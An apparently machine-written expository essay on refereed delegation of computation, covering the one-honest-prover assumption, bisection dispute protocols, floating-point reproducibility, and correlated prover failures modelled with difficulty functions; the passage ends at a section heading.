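# The at-least-one-honest-server assumption and correlated errors among provers

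## Delegating a computation to several servers, and the ways to trust them

Refereed delegation is a way for a weak computer to get a correct answer from stronger computers that it does not trust. The weak computer gives the same task to two or more servers and compares their results. If the results differ, it runs a short procedure that exposes a wrong one, using a small fraction of the computation the task requires. Cryptographers and complexity theorists developed the idea between the late 1980s and the early 2010s, and several blockchains now settle disputes about transactions with protocols derived from it. The guarantee requires only that at least one server follows the protocol and computes correctly, whatever the others do. This condition is called the at-least-one-honest assumption.

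Suppose a graduate student with a laptop needs to run a heavy analysis of genome data. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, put the price of renting a hundred computers for twelve hours at under $200. One such computer would need fifty days to do the same work. The student cannot check the result by hand, so she pays two data centres to run the same program on the same data. The next morning, she receives two result files that differ.

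At least one file is wrong, and she does not have fifty days to find out which. Walfish and Blumberg list misconfiguration, data corrupted in storage or transit, and hardware problems as possible causes, alongside malicious operation, and they think a customer is unlikely to detect any of these from outside. A provider may also cut corners. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which presents a protocol for machine learning jobs, describes a lazy server that trains a model for less time than it claims and returns an approximation. All this assumes that the program has exactly one right output, which every correct machine reproduces bit for bit. Neural networks do not automatically meet this condition, because different graphics processors add numbers in different orders and round differently. Arun and colleagues had to write their own library of arithmetic routines to get identical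 results.

The student is the *client*, the party that delegates the task. Each data centre is a *prover*, a party that claims an answer and may have to defend it. A prover that is a computer running a given program is usually called a *server*. The *referee* is the weak party that settles disputes between provers with far less work than the task itself takes. The laptop can be the referee here, while on a blockchain the referee is a small program stored on the chain.

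*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) calls a prover *honest* if it runs the algorithm that the protocol specifies. The prover's motive does not affect this. A malicious prover may deviate from the algorithm in any way. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) uses "truthful" to mean the same as "honest".

*Soundness* is the property that protects the client from false answers. Write f for the program and x for the input. With a single prover, a protocol is sound if, whatever the prover does, the client accepts some y ≠ f(x) only with negligible probability ε, a number that the designer can push so low (2⁻¹⁰⁰, say) that nobody need worry about it. A cheating prover can still leave the client empty-handed, because the client may have to reject everything it sends. With two competing provers, Kol and Raz ask for more:

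If at least one prover is honest, then Pr[client outputs f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, whatever the other prover does.

The client now always gets an answer, and that answer is almost certainly correct, but only if at least one server is honest.

### Four ways to trust an answer

Rerunning the job on a machine that the client trusts would defeat the purpose of delegating it because, as Arun and colleagues observe, a client with access to such a machine would have sent the job there in the first place. Walfish and Blumberg mention two partial remedies: auditing a small sample of answers, which works only if errors are fairly frequent, and using trusted hardware, which must itself work correctly. The other options differ mainly in what the client has to assume about the servers.

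A single untrusted server can send a proof along with its output. In the schemes that Walfish and Blumberg survey, the client and server first translate the program into a circuit of elementary logic gates. The server runs the circuit and records the value on every wire in a transcript. If the output is wrong, no valid transcript exists for it. Reading the whole transcript would take the client as much work as running the program, so the server encodes it as a longer string that lets the client detect an invalid transcript by checking a few randomly chosen places. The client doesn't need to assume that the server behaves well, but it must know the program, the input (or a fingerprint of it) and the claimed output, and many of the schemes also rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

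The drawback is that producing a proof takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as running the program, according to Arun and colleagues. For a neural network of 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, they cite proof times of over a minute for a single forward pass and about fifteen minutes for one training step. With a ten-thousandfold slowdown, the student's twelve-hour computation would take nearly fourteen years on the same hundred machines.

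Majority voting uses three or more servers, and the client accepts the answer that most of them return. This takes almost no work from the client, but it fails if most servers return the same wrong answer, so two colluding servers out of three can defeat it. Walfish and Blumberg object that it can also fail without collusion, because replication "assumes that failures are uncorrelated", while cloud platforms often use the same hardware and software throughout.

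Multi-prover interactive proofs, which Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced in 1988, do not require any server to be honest. The provers may all want to deceive the referee and may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questioning starts. The referee asks each prover related questions in private and compares the replies. A prover that does not know what the others were asked cannot adjust its answers to match theirs. *Verifiable computation using multiple provers* (Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues, 2014) builds a delegation system with two provers on this basis. The ban on communication is hard to enforce, because even a client that hires data centres from rival firms has no obvious way to check that they are not in contact over the internet while it questions them.

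In refereed delegation, when two servers return different results, the referee narrows the dispute to one elementary step, carries out that step itself, and dismisses the server that got it wrong. Chen, McCauley and Singh sort most existing protocols into games of cooperation, where the provers act as a team, and games of conflict, where they compete. Multi-prover proofs are games of cooperation, and refereed delegation descends from games of conflict.

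The client needs one honest server but need not know which one it is, and the others may collude. *VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, describes such a system for computations over large public logs such as Bitcoin's. Its client learns the correct result even if all the dishonest servers cooperate to deceive it, and even if no two servers agree. The paper's worked example has three servers, one of which an attacker has altered to compute a different function. A vote would also have handled that case, but not two altered servers, which refereed delegation can handle. The overhead is also modest compared with that of a proof. Hiring two servers at least doubles the bill, and Arun and colleagues estimate the total overhead for machine learning jobs at less than a factor of ten.

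Suppose the client hires n servers and t of them are dishonest. A majority vote works only if t < n/2, while refereed delegation needs just one honest server, so t can be as high as n − 1. A single-server proof protects the client even when t = n, and so does a multi-prover proof if the provers stay isolated. Any group of servers that meets the condition for a majority vote also meets the one for refereed delegation. Refereed delegation and multi-prover proofs can't be ranked this way, because the first requires an honest server, the second requires isolation, and neither condition can replace the other.

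### The lineage of refereed games

The model began as a problem about unreliable communication. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990; presented at a cryptography conference in 1988) describes a weak verifier that consults an all-powerful, trustworthy oracle while an adversary alters some but not all of the messages. The verifier cannot tell which messages are intact. The paper points out that this is essentially equivalent to consulting several oracles, at least one of them trustworthy and at least one a cheat. It gives the example of two lawyers who know a case thoroughly and argue before a judge who has little time. One of the lawyers wants the judge to get the facts right, because they favour his client. The paper sets aside the situation in which cheats are a minority as uninteresting, since a vote would settle it.

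In their simplest protocol, the verifier shows both oracles the opening position of a two-player game and asks which side can force a win. If they disagree, each plays the side it named. An honest oracle has named the side that can win and makes the best moves, so it wins, and the verifier only has to follow the moves and see how the game ends. Many questions can be translated into games of this kind, including every question in the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. Feige and colleagues proved that in the main version of their model the verifier can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

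Feige and Kilian extended the model in 1997. In their version, one prover argues that the answer is yes, the other argues that it is no, and each exchanges private messages with the verifier. According to Kol and Raz's summary of the results, games with one round of questions and answers capture exactly PSPACE, and games with a polynomial number of rounds capture exactly EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time.

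These provers have unlimited computing power, which no data centre has. For delegation to be practical, the honest server must do little more work than running the program takes. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) gave a protocol for any efficiently computable function. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically, and security rests on a collision-resistant hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. They also built a prototype, Quin, that handled ordinary Windows programs, and tried it on commercial cloud servers.

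In the journal article that followed, *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) compare their approach with the single-server techniques of the time, which they found inefficient for the client or the server, limited in the functions they could handle, or dependent on many rounds of interaction. They also give a one-round protocol for a class of computations that parallelise well. It is sound even against servers with unlimited computing power, whereas the one-round single-server protocols then known were sound only against servers with limited power.

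Kol and Raz independently reached a similar one-round result, using the same idea of delegating work to "competing clouds", and worked out how much communication more rounds can save. For a circuit with s gates and depth d (the longest chain of gates from input to output), a protocol with r rounds needs about d^(1/r) bits of communication, times a factor polynomial in log s. Ignoring that factor, a circuit of depth 10,000 needs about 10,000 bits in one round and 100 bits in two.

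Arun and colleagues trace optimistic rollups, blockchain systems that process transactions off the main chain and let others dispute the results, back to the work of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. According to Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, one of the 2013 protocols is in commercial use, where it gives competing provers a financial reason to tell the truth. Their paper extends the two-prover setting to the question of which of two machine learning models is more accurate, and they mention debate between AI systems before a weaker judge as a related field with different methods and goals.

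### Honesty as a premise

The theorems of refereed delegation have a common form: if one server is honest, the client gets the right answer. How often the "if" holds is outside the proof. The client's whole risk has two parts:

Pr[client accepts a wrong answer] ≤ Pr[no server is honest] + ε

Designers can make ε as small as they like, but cryptography does not reduce the other term, so in practice that term accounts for nearly all of the risk.

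For deliberate cheating, there is a decent argument that the term is small, because a single server's refusal to join the plot would ruin it. Van den Hooff and colleagues reason along these lines. A client would hardly hire operators it thought dishonest, so the threat it faces is an attacker who compromises or coerces one server or another. A pool of servers protects the client against that, but the argument depends heavily on the servers being independent.

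A server with a faulty chip or a miscompiled program does not run the algorithm that the protocol specifies, so it counts as dishonest even if its owner means well. One fault can also affect every server at once, without any collusion. Suppose both of the student's data centres had installed the same numerical library, and the library mishandled a rare pattern that occurs in her data. Both would return the same wrong file, and she would see that the two match and publish. The opening step of the game-playing protocol of Feige and colleagues includes the instruction "If their answers agree V stops", where V is the verifier. In *Verde* too, identical outputs mean that no dispute takes place, so the referee does not step in.

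Two or more provers that fail on the same input suffer a *common-mode failure*. If they also give the same wrong answer, the failure is a *shared error*, and nothing alerts the client. If every server gives a different wrong answer, a dispute begins, but as Arun and colleagues acknowledge, the referee exposes all the servers but one and then accepts the remaining server's wrong output.

A majority vote also cannot detect an error that the servers share. A proof from a single server can expose one, at least when the fault lies in the execution, because a wrong output has no valid transcript, whatever caused the error. Voting and refereed delegation take little work because they start by comparing the servers' answers with one another instead of checking them against the program, so they depend on the servers failing independently. Arun and colleagues close their paper by asking for a supply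 of providers unlikely to collude or "suffer related faults", for instance because they rent space in the same third-party data centre. Real servers often share much more than a data centre. They may have the same specification, code or processor design, and servers that are AI models may have the same training data or weights. How likely is such a group to contain at least one server that is honest on a given input, and how could a client find out when it doesn't?

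## How one honest server is enough, and what the proof takes for granted

The student has two result files that differ and a laptop that cannot rerun the job. She can still find a bad file, because both data centres started the same program on the same data, so there must be a step in the run where the two machines' states first differed. In Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocol, the referee searches for that step and then carries it out itself. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) restates the protocol for blockchains, and the description below follows that version.

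### Finding the disputed step

A machine's *state* is everything it holds at one moment, including the contents of its memory and registers. Each instruction turns one state into the next:

Sᵢ₊₁ = STEP(Sᵢ)

The first state, S₀, contains the program and the input, and the last, Sₜ, contains the output. The sequence from S₀ to Sₜ is the *trace*.

A single state can run to gigabytes, so the servers send the referee hashes instead. A server hashes each word of its memory, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and the last hash is its *root*. If any word changes, so does the root. Sending the root therefore commits a server to the whole state, and the server can later prove what any single word was. It sends the word and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the referee uses them to recompute the root and checks that it matches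 the one sent earlier. For a memory of 2³⁰ words and hashes of 32 bytes, the proof needs 30 hashes, which is under a kilobyte.

Take a program that runs for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps. Servers A and B agree on the root for S₀ but report different roots for the final state. The referee asks both for their root at the halfway point. If the two roots match, it goes on to search the second half, and if they differ, the first half. Suppose the servers' states are identical up to step 700,000 and differ from step 700,001 onwards:

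| Round | Step compared | Roots | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differ | 655,360 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | differ | 700,000 to 700,001 |

Each round halves the interval, so 20 rounds are enough, and each server sends only 640 bytes of hashes in total. A trace a thousand times as long would need ten more rounds.

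Both servers now give the same root for step 700,000 and different roots for step 700,001. The referee does not have the gigabytes of data that the agreed root summarizes, but one instruction reads and writes only a few words. Server A sends those words in an *access log*, with the hashes that tie each of them to the agreed root. The referee works through the instruction, checks that the log lists the addresses the instruction uses, and verifies each value. For each new value the instruction writes, the referee recomputes the root. If the final root matches the one A claimed, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

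To show that an honest server always wins, let Mᵢ be the true root after step i, and suppose A is honest, so it always reports Mᵢ. When the search begins, the servers agree at the left end of the interval and disagree at the right end. Every round preserves this, since a match moves the left end and a mismatch moves the right end. The search stops when the two ends are one step apart, at i and i + 1. Both servers report Mᵢ at step i, but at step i + 1, A reports Mᵢ₊₁ and B reports something else. The referee runs the instruction from the true state and gets Mᵢ₊₁, so A wins.

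B can choose which step the referee examines by lying during the search. Whichever step it chooses, it will have endorsed a true state and then a false successor. It can avoid being caught only by forging an access log, which would require two different inputs with the same hash.

Arun and colleagues adapted this procedure to neural networks, where a state consists of the model's weights and the optimiser's records, and a single training step is a huge computation. Their search has two phases. The first finds the earliest training step on which the servers disagree. Hashing the model after every step would be slow, so the servers save a limited number of checkpoints and rerun the disputed stretch with more closely spaced ones. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a server in a dispute repeats less than 6% of the training. With 100, the figure drops to about 1%, but the stored weights of an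 eight-billion-parameter model take up a few terabytes.

The second phase divides the training step into operators, such as a single matrix multiplication, and finds the first one on which the servers differ. If the servers disagree about which operator comes next or what its inputs were, the referee can settle the dispute using the model's description and the hashes. If they agree on all of that but report different outputs, the referee runs the operator itself, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

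### More than two servers

With p servers, the referee can repeat the search, removing at least one server each time, until the remaining servers agree. Nehab and Teixeira point out that everyone's effort then grows in proportion to p. On a blockchain, anybody can join under as many names as they like, so an attacker could force an honest server into an overwhelming number of disputes. A knockout tournament seems the obvious remedy, because an honest server among 1,000 would have to win only about ten matches.

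An attacker can exploit the simple version of the tournament by entering a false answer under one name and the correct answer under another. The second entry reports the same final root as the honest server, so the two have nothing to dispute and the referee has to treat them as a team. If the attacker's entry plays for the team, it can lose on purpose by giving a false root halfway through the trace, which eliminates the correct answer. If every member plays, the team may split over intermediate roots, and in the worst case the colluders force the honest server to defend every step of the computation.

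Arun and colleagues merge servers that claim the same output and call the extension to more than two servers trivial. The objection seems to apply to their scheme too, at least when strangers can join, because two servers that report the same final checkpoint may still report different earlier ones.

Nehab and Teixeira solve this by making each server commit to its entire trace at the start. The server builds a second Merkle tree whose leaves are the state roots after every step, and sends its root. Servers with the same commitment form a team, and any member can answer for it. Since the referee checks each answer against the commitment, a saboteur can't give a false one. It can refuse to answer, but then an honest teammate can answer.

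Hashing the state after every instruction is very slow, so in practice the servers first hash it at long intervals, then at shorter ones within the disputed interval. Nehab and Teixeira tested this on a program of about ten billion instructions that computed household electricity bills under Linux. One honest server faced 300 dishonest ones and won in nine rounds, which took 128 minutes with every process running on one 48-core machine. The initial hashing at long intervals lengthened the honest server's run from 109 to 250 seconds.

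### Five premises

The proof assumes that at least one server is honest and takes part in the dispute. It also assumes that every party works from the same specification, the computation is deterministic, the referee executes its one step correctly, and the hash function resists collisions.

The specification fixes the starting state and the rule for moving from one state to the next. If it leaves something open, two honest servers can interpret it differently, and the referee will side with the one whose interpretation matches its own. If the specification is complete but wrong, the proof still holds, but the client gets the wrong result. For example, every honest server will reproduce a bug in the student's own program, because the bug is part of the specification. Gensyn, the company behind *Verde*, describes the same limitation in its software for repeatable AI runs, which issues a receipt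 with every output. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain that the receipt ties an output to a particular model and prompt but doesn't guarantee that the model is correct.

Without determinism, a state has no single correct next state. A program that reads the clock or draws random numbers can take two honest servers to different states, and the search will end at a step that both executed faithfully. The referee then dismisses one of them without good reason. In a dispute between an honest server and a cheating one, it may dismiss the honest one. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for checking language model outputs by re-execution, notes that an equality check cannot resolve a dispute without bit-level reproducibility. Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA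 graphics processor and an Apple one produce three different sequences from the same seed. The researchers compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so that every machine gets the same one.

An error in the referee does more damage than an error in a server. If the referee mishandles one rare instruction, an attacker who knows this can execute the program correctly up to that instruction, report the root that the faulty referee will compute, and continue from there. The attacker will then beat every honest server. The referee's program is far smaller than most of the tasks it judges, which makes it easier to inspect, but it must handle every instruction that could be disputed. This is difficult for machine learning on a blockchain. Ethereum's virtual machine, for example, has no native support for floating-point numbers, and Arun and colleagues leave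 building a referee that can run there to future work.

The hash function is the least worrying of the five. If an attacker could find collisions, two servers might report the same root while holding different states, and a forged access log could pass inspection. For a sound 256-bit hash, finding a collision by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations, which is computationally infeasible.

The last premise is easy to overlook because it concerns conduct during the dispute. The honest server must have the input data, notice that somebody is contesting its answer and reply before each deadline. The referee cannot tell a power cut from a refusal to answer, and Nehab and Teixeira's referee eliminates a team that stays silent for too long. Long deadlines protect honest servers from outages but let dishonest ones drag out the dispute. In systems where one server posts a result and others may challenge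 it, a wrong result becomes final when the challenge period ends if the honest server computes the right answer but doesn't submit a challenge.

### When every server is wrong

If all the servers make the same error, their final roots match and the search never starts. In a tournament, they would all be on one team and would win unopposed.

If the wrong answers differ, the search runs normally, but the referee can still accept one of them, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose server A makes its first error at step 300,000 and server B makes an unrelated one at step 700,000. The search leads to step 300,000, where B is right and A is wrong. The referee correctly dismisses A, then accepts B's wrong output without checking step 700,000.

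More generally, if every server errs, each for the first time at a different step, the one whose first error comes latest wins. This holds as long as the search finds the earliest difference, which Nehab and Teixeira's second tree ensures. An attacker can exploit this by running the program faithfully until the final step and writing the answer it wants there. It will beat any rival with an accidental error earlier in its trace, so a usually reliable server offers no protection on an input where it errs.

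A shared error can also go undetected when the servers disagree. Suppose both servers make the same mistake at step 300,000, and B makes another at step 700,000. Their roots match until step 700,000, so the search passes over the first mistake. The referee examines the later step, starting from a state that is already wrong. It correctly rules that A executed that instruction properly and declares A the winner, even though A's final answer is false.

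The client can get a warning only if the servers first disagree at a step that both execute wrongly. Even then, the basic two-server protocol gives none, because the referee tests only A's claim and B wins by default if A fails. In Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, each team must supply a valid access log for its own claim. Neither could, so the referee would eliminate both, and the client would get no answer but would know that something was wrong.

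### Identical bits from different machines

A client worried about shared errors would want servers whose processors and code differ as much as possible. But the protocol favors similar servers, because honest servers must agree on every bit of every state. This is fairly easy with whole-number arithmetic, but neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers. These have a fixed number of digits, so a computer has to round after nearly every operation, and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

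*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a result, using a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Let a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1. Then (a + b) + c is 1. But b + c is −65,503, which the format cannot represent and rounds to −65,504, so a + (b + c) is 0. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA graphics processors, the L40S returned 0 and the A100 returned 0.0020. In a refereed dispute between servers using these processors, one server would have lost even though neither processor was faulty.

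This problem arose in volunteer computing long before it arose with language models. BOINC, a platform through which people donate time on their home computers, has an option called *homogeneous redundancy*. Its scheduler sends all copies of a job to machines with the same operating system and type of processor, so that correct results match exactly. But a flaw in that operating system or type of processor can then affect every copy.

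RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues wrote for *Verde*, makes different processors produce the same bits. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum. The entries do not depend on one another, so RepOps computes them in parallel, in whatever order suits the hardware. Within each entry, it adds the terms one at a time in a fixed order. Adding them serially leaves some of the processor's capacity idle, especially on small matrices.

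Arun and colleagues say in their introduction that the extra time is less than 30% for matrices with dimensions above about a thousand, but in their benchmarks it was about 35% on an NVIDIA T4 and 60 to 70% on an RTX 3090. For a Llama model with one billion parameters on an A100, inference took 58% longer and training 67% longer than with the standard library. On the smaller T4, inference with the same model took 218% longer and training 374% longer, so the frequently quoted figure of about 60% depends on having suitable hardware. These tests used 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor at a time.

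Since then, Donaghy and colleagues, who also work at Gensyn, have used RepOps to train a model of 1.6 billion parameters on a cluster. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary machine, such as a computer with an Apple chip, and compare the result bit for bit. They found that fixing the order of addition was not enough. Some processors compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's graphics processors replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps makes all the others do the same. In general, they make every machine match the least capable one in the group.

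RepOps and homogeneous redundancy give up different kinds of diversity. With RepOps, the client can hire servers with different processors, and a faulty chip should be detectable because any honest machine would have produced different bits. But every server runs the same numerical library. If RepOps gets a function wrong for some input, an Apple chip and an NVIDIA chip will produce the same wrong number and their roots will match, and the referee may well use RepOps too.

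Reproducibility requires a specification so exact that every correct program yields the same bits, but the programs don't have to share code. Two teams could write separate libraries to the rules that RepOps follows, and a bug in one would then show up as a disagreement. However, these rules cover every rounding, so a second library would take a lot of work to write, and its developers would have little freedom to speed it up.

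One way round this is to use integer arithmetic, because adding integers gives the same sum in any order unless the total overflows. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, converts a model's weights to integers and runs the whole model without floating-point numbers. A language model with 107 billion parameters gave exactly the same output split across three machines as it did on one. The integer version is a slightly different program from the original. In a test on a much smaller model, the two versions picked the same next token at 509 of 512 positions. Karim leaves a guarantee against dishonest servers to future work, and all the machines ran the same software, so they would still share any bug in it.

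Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, comes closer to having both reproducibility and separate code. Chen compared two programs for the same operation, one built with the toolkit CUTLASS and the other with Triton. Both multiply 8-bit integers exactly, then rescale and round the result. They differ only in the rescaling. With a model's ordinary scale factors, the programs agreed bit for bit in 8 of 196 layers. When Chen restricted the scale factors to powers of two, they agreed in all 196, because multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent and causes no rounding, so the order of the multiplications no longer matters.

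The restriction had little effect on accuracy. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48% on models of three sizes. Chen used only one type of graphics processor and did not set up a dispute protocol. Still, the result suggests that a client can ask for identical bits without making every server use the same kernel, if the designers choose the number format with that in mind.

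Badash and colleagues wrote a simulator that reproduces a graphics processor's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, without changing the graphics processor's program. To work out the order of addition and the rounding rules, they fed specially chosen numbers to NVIDIA's matrix units. The simulator reproduced matrix products of 4,096 by 4,096 entries exactly in every test. A referee could use such a simulator to check a step that ran on a known type of graphics processor. Honest servers with different types would still get different results, though, so the client would have to name one type in the specification and require everyone without it to simulate it.

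### Answers within a tolerance

The alternative is to stop requiring results to match bit for bit. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for verifying language model outputs, acknowledges that exact comparison works when everyone uses the same hardware and software. Real providers use different hardware and software, and according to the paper they will probably need statistical checks that allow for harmless variation.

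*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the dispute protocol on this basis. Servers run their usual software on their usual hardware, with settings that add only 0.3% to the running time of an eight-billion-parameter model. A challenger objects only if the results differ by more than a published threshold. The search then narrows the dispute to one operator, much as in *Verde*, except that results count as different only if they differ by more than the threshold for that operator. Everyone must use the same thresholds, or two honest parties could disagree about which part of the computation is at fault.

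Yao and colleagues use two kinds of limit. The first is a mathematical bound on the rounding error, derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. A referee can apply it without trusting anyone, but it is loose. Attackers who knew the bound and made small changes throughout the computation altered the model's next token in up to 2.4% of attempts. The second is based on measured differences between four types of graphics processor, with a threefold safety margin. For language models, these thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical bound, and none of the attacks succeeded against them.

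Applying the tighter thresholds requires rerunning the operator on real hardware, and Yao and colleagues give this job to a small committee that decides by majority vote. Their scheme allows more diverse hardware among the servers, but the last stage of the dispute depends on an honest majority of the committee rather than on one honest server. If most of the committee's machines have the same fault, the vote will be wrong.

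A tolerance also hides small faults. Chen tested a set of seven checks for comparing numerical programs by planting errors, five of which were plausible mistakes in scaling or rounding. The checks allowed results to differ by one step between neighbouring 16-bit numbers, the smallest tolerance that permits any legitimate difference. They missed four of the five mistakes in every trial. Each mistake moved a result by at most one step, as did legitimate differences between correct programs, so no threshold could have separated them.

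## The probability that every prover is wrong on the same input

Apart from the negligible ε, the client's risk in refereed delegation is the *all-wrong probability*, the chance that every prover is wrong on a given input. The obvious estimate is pᵏ, where p is the failure rate of one prover and k is the number of provers. If each of three servers is wrong on 1% of jobs, this gives 0.01³, or one job in a million.

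Multiplying the servers' failure probabilities is valid only if one server's failure does not make another's more likely. In the 1980s, two researchers at NASA showed that this condition is unlikely to hold even for programs written by people who have never been in contact.

### Hard inputs and easy inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. They imagined the population of programs that such teams might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of this population that fails on x, which is also the probability that a program drawn at random from it fails on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in the review *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ the *difficulty function*.

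The model contains two random choices. One picks the input, X, according to how often each input comes up in use. The other picks k provers from the population, each without regard to the rest. For a fixed input x, the draws are independent, so

Pr[all k fail on x] = θ(x)ᵏ

Averaging over the inputs gives the all-wrong probability:

Pr[all k fail] = E[θ(X)ᵏ]

The obvious estimate, pᵏ, is (E[θ])ᵏ, which takes the average first and the power afterwards. For two provers, the gap between the two results is the variance of θ, because the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

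E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

A variance is never negative, so the probability that two provers fail together is at least p². By Jensen's inequality, the probability that all provers in a larger group of n fail together is at least pⁿ. These probabilities equal p² and pⁿ only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose each prover's failure probability θ is 0.001 on 99% of inputs and 0.9 on the other 1%. The average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 1%. Two provers fail together with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9², or about 0.81%, whereas independence would give 0.01%. Five provers all fail on about 0.59% of inputs, compared with one in ten billion under independence. Each further prover removes only about a tenth of the remaining risk. The client would need 88 provers to bring the risk below one in a million, compared with three under independence.

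About 90% of the failures in this example occur on the hard inputs, so if one prover is wrong, the input is probably hard, and the chance that a second prover is also wrong rises from 1% to 81%. In general, this conditional chance is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. The two provers have had no contact and their failures are independent on any given input, but they fail together because they face the same input.

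Whether the provers fail independently depends on how much θ varies across inputs, and a low failure rate doesn't ensure independence. If θ were 0.3 on every input, the provers would fail often but independently.

These results are averages over all the groups that the client might have drawn. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs and so never fail together. But a client seldom knows which inputs each program fails on, and estimating θ for even one input would mean running many separately written programs on it. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the dependence between programs rather than assume a value.

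An average can also understate the benefit of a second program. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding a second program halves the average failure rate, from 0.001 to 0.0005. But the failure rate that a buyer can rule out with 99% confidence falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, because the second program protects the buyer if the first is unusually bad.

Another limitation is that the model assumes inputs arrive at random, with fixed frequencies. This suits the student and her genome data, but on a blockchain an attacker may be able to choose the input. An attacker who can recognise hard inputs will send only those, and two provers from the example would then both fail 81% of the time instead of 0.81%. The risk from such an attacker depends on the highest value of θ, however rare hard inputs are in ordinary use.

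The model is also optimistic because it assumes that provers' errors are correlated only through the difficulty of the input. Provers that copy from each other or use the same faulty library may fail together even more often than the model predicts. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes a way to detect this extra dependence between two language models. The method estimates each task's difficulty from the failure rate of the other models in the test. It then checks whether the pair fails together more often than two unconnected models would on tasks of that difficulty.

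### Copies of one program

If all k provers run the same deterministic program, the population contains only that program. It either fails on an input or does not, so θ(x) is always 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, which means that

E[θᵏ] = E[θ] = p

Identical copies of a prover are all wrong exactly as often as one copy is. If θ has mean p, its variance is at most p(1 − p), and identical copies reach this maximum.

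Extra copies still help against faults that affect one machine at a time, such as a worn-out disk. But Littlewood and colleagues note that copying a component also copies any fault in its design.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a model can give different answers, but they can still fail together almost as often as their individual failure rates allow. In an experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, close to the maximum possible 37.2% and far above the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Failures were also strongly dependent when neither agent saw the other's output, so one agent passing its mistakes to the other cannot fully explain the result.

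### Provers from different populations

A client can try to avoid shared difficulties by choosing provers that people built in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. One prover now comes from population A and the other from population B. The two populations might use different programming languages or testing methods, for example. Each has its own difficulty function, and the two provers fail together with probability

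E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for B, in which case both provers are wrong on the same input less often than they would be if their errors were independent.

For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Provers from A fail on 1.9% of the first kind and 0.1% of the second, and provers from B do the reverse. Every prover fails on 1% of inputs on average, so two that failed independently would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. Two provers from A both fail on about 0.018% of inputs, while a prover from A and one from B both fail on only 0.0019%.

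Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this has much practical use, because they see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same mathematics to AI models that write code and the models or people that check it for flaws. If both functions depend on a single underlying difficulty, and neither falls as that difficulty rises, the covariance cannot be negative. It can be negative only if something makes an input harder for one population and easier for the other.

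Mixing populations can help even when the covariance is positive. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative,

E[θ_A·θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of a pure A pair and a pure B pair, but it may still do worse than the better of the two. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if B's programs are much less reliable than A's, two programs from A can be safer. They also describe a case in which two mediocre but very different methods beat any pair built from the two best.

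Littlewood and Miller found a rule for dividing programs among methods in systems that, like refereed delegation, work as long as one program does. Other things being equal, a designer with three methods and five programs to commission should divide them 2–2–1 rather than 3–1–1. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for a majority vote among three programs. According to Littlewood and colleagues, one can construct cases in which using different methods makes the vote less reliable.

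### Failures with a common cause

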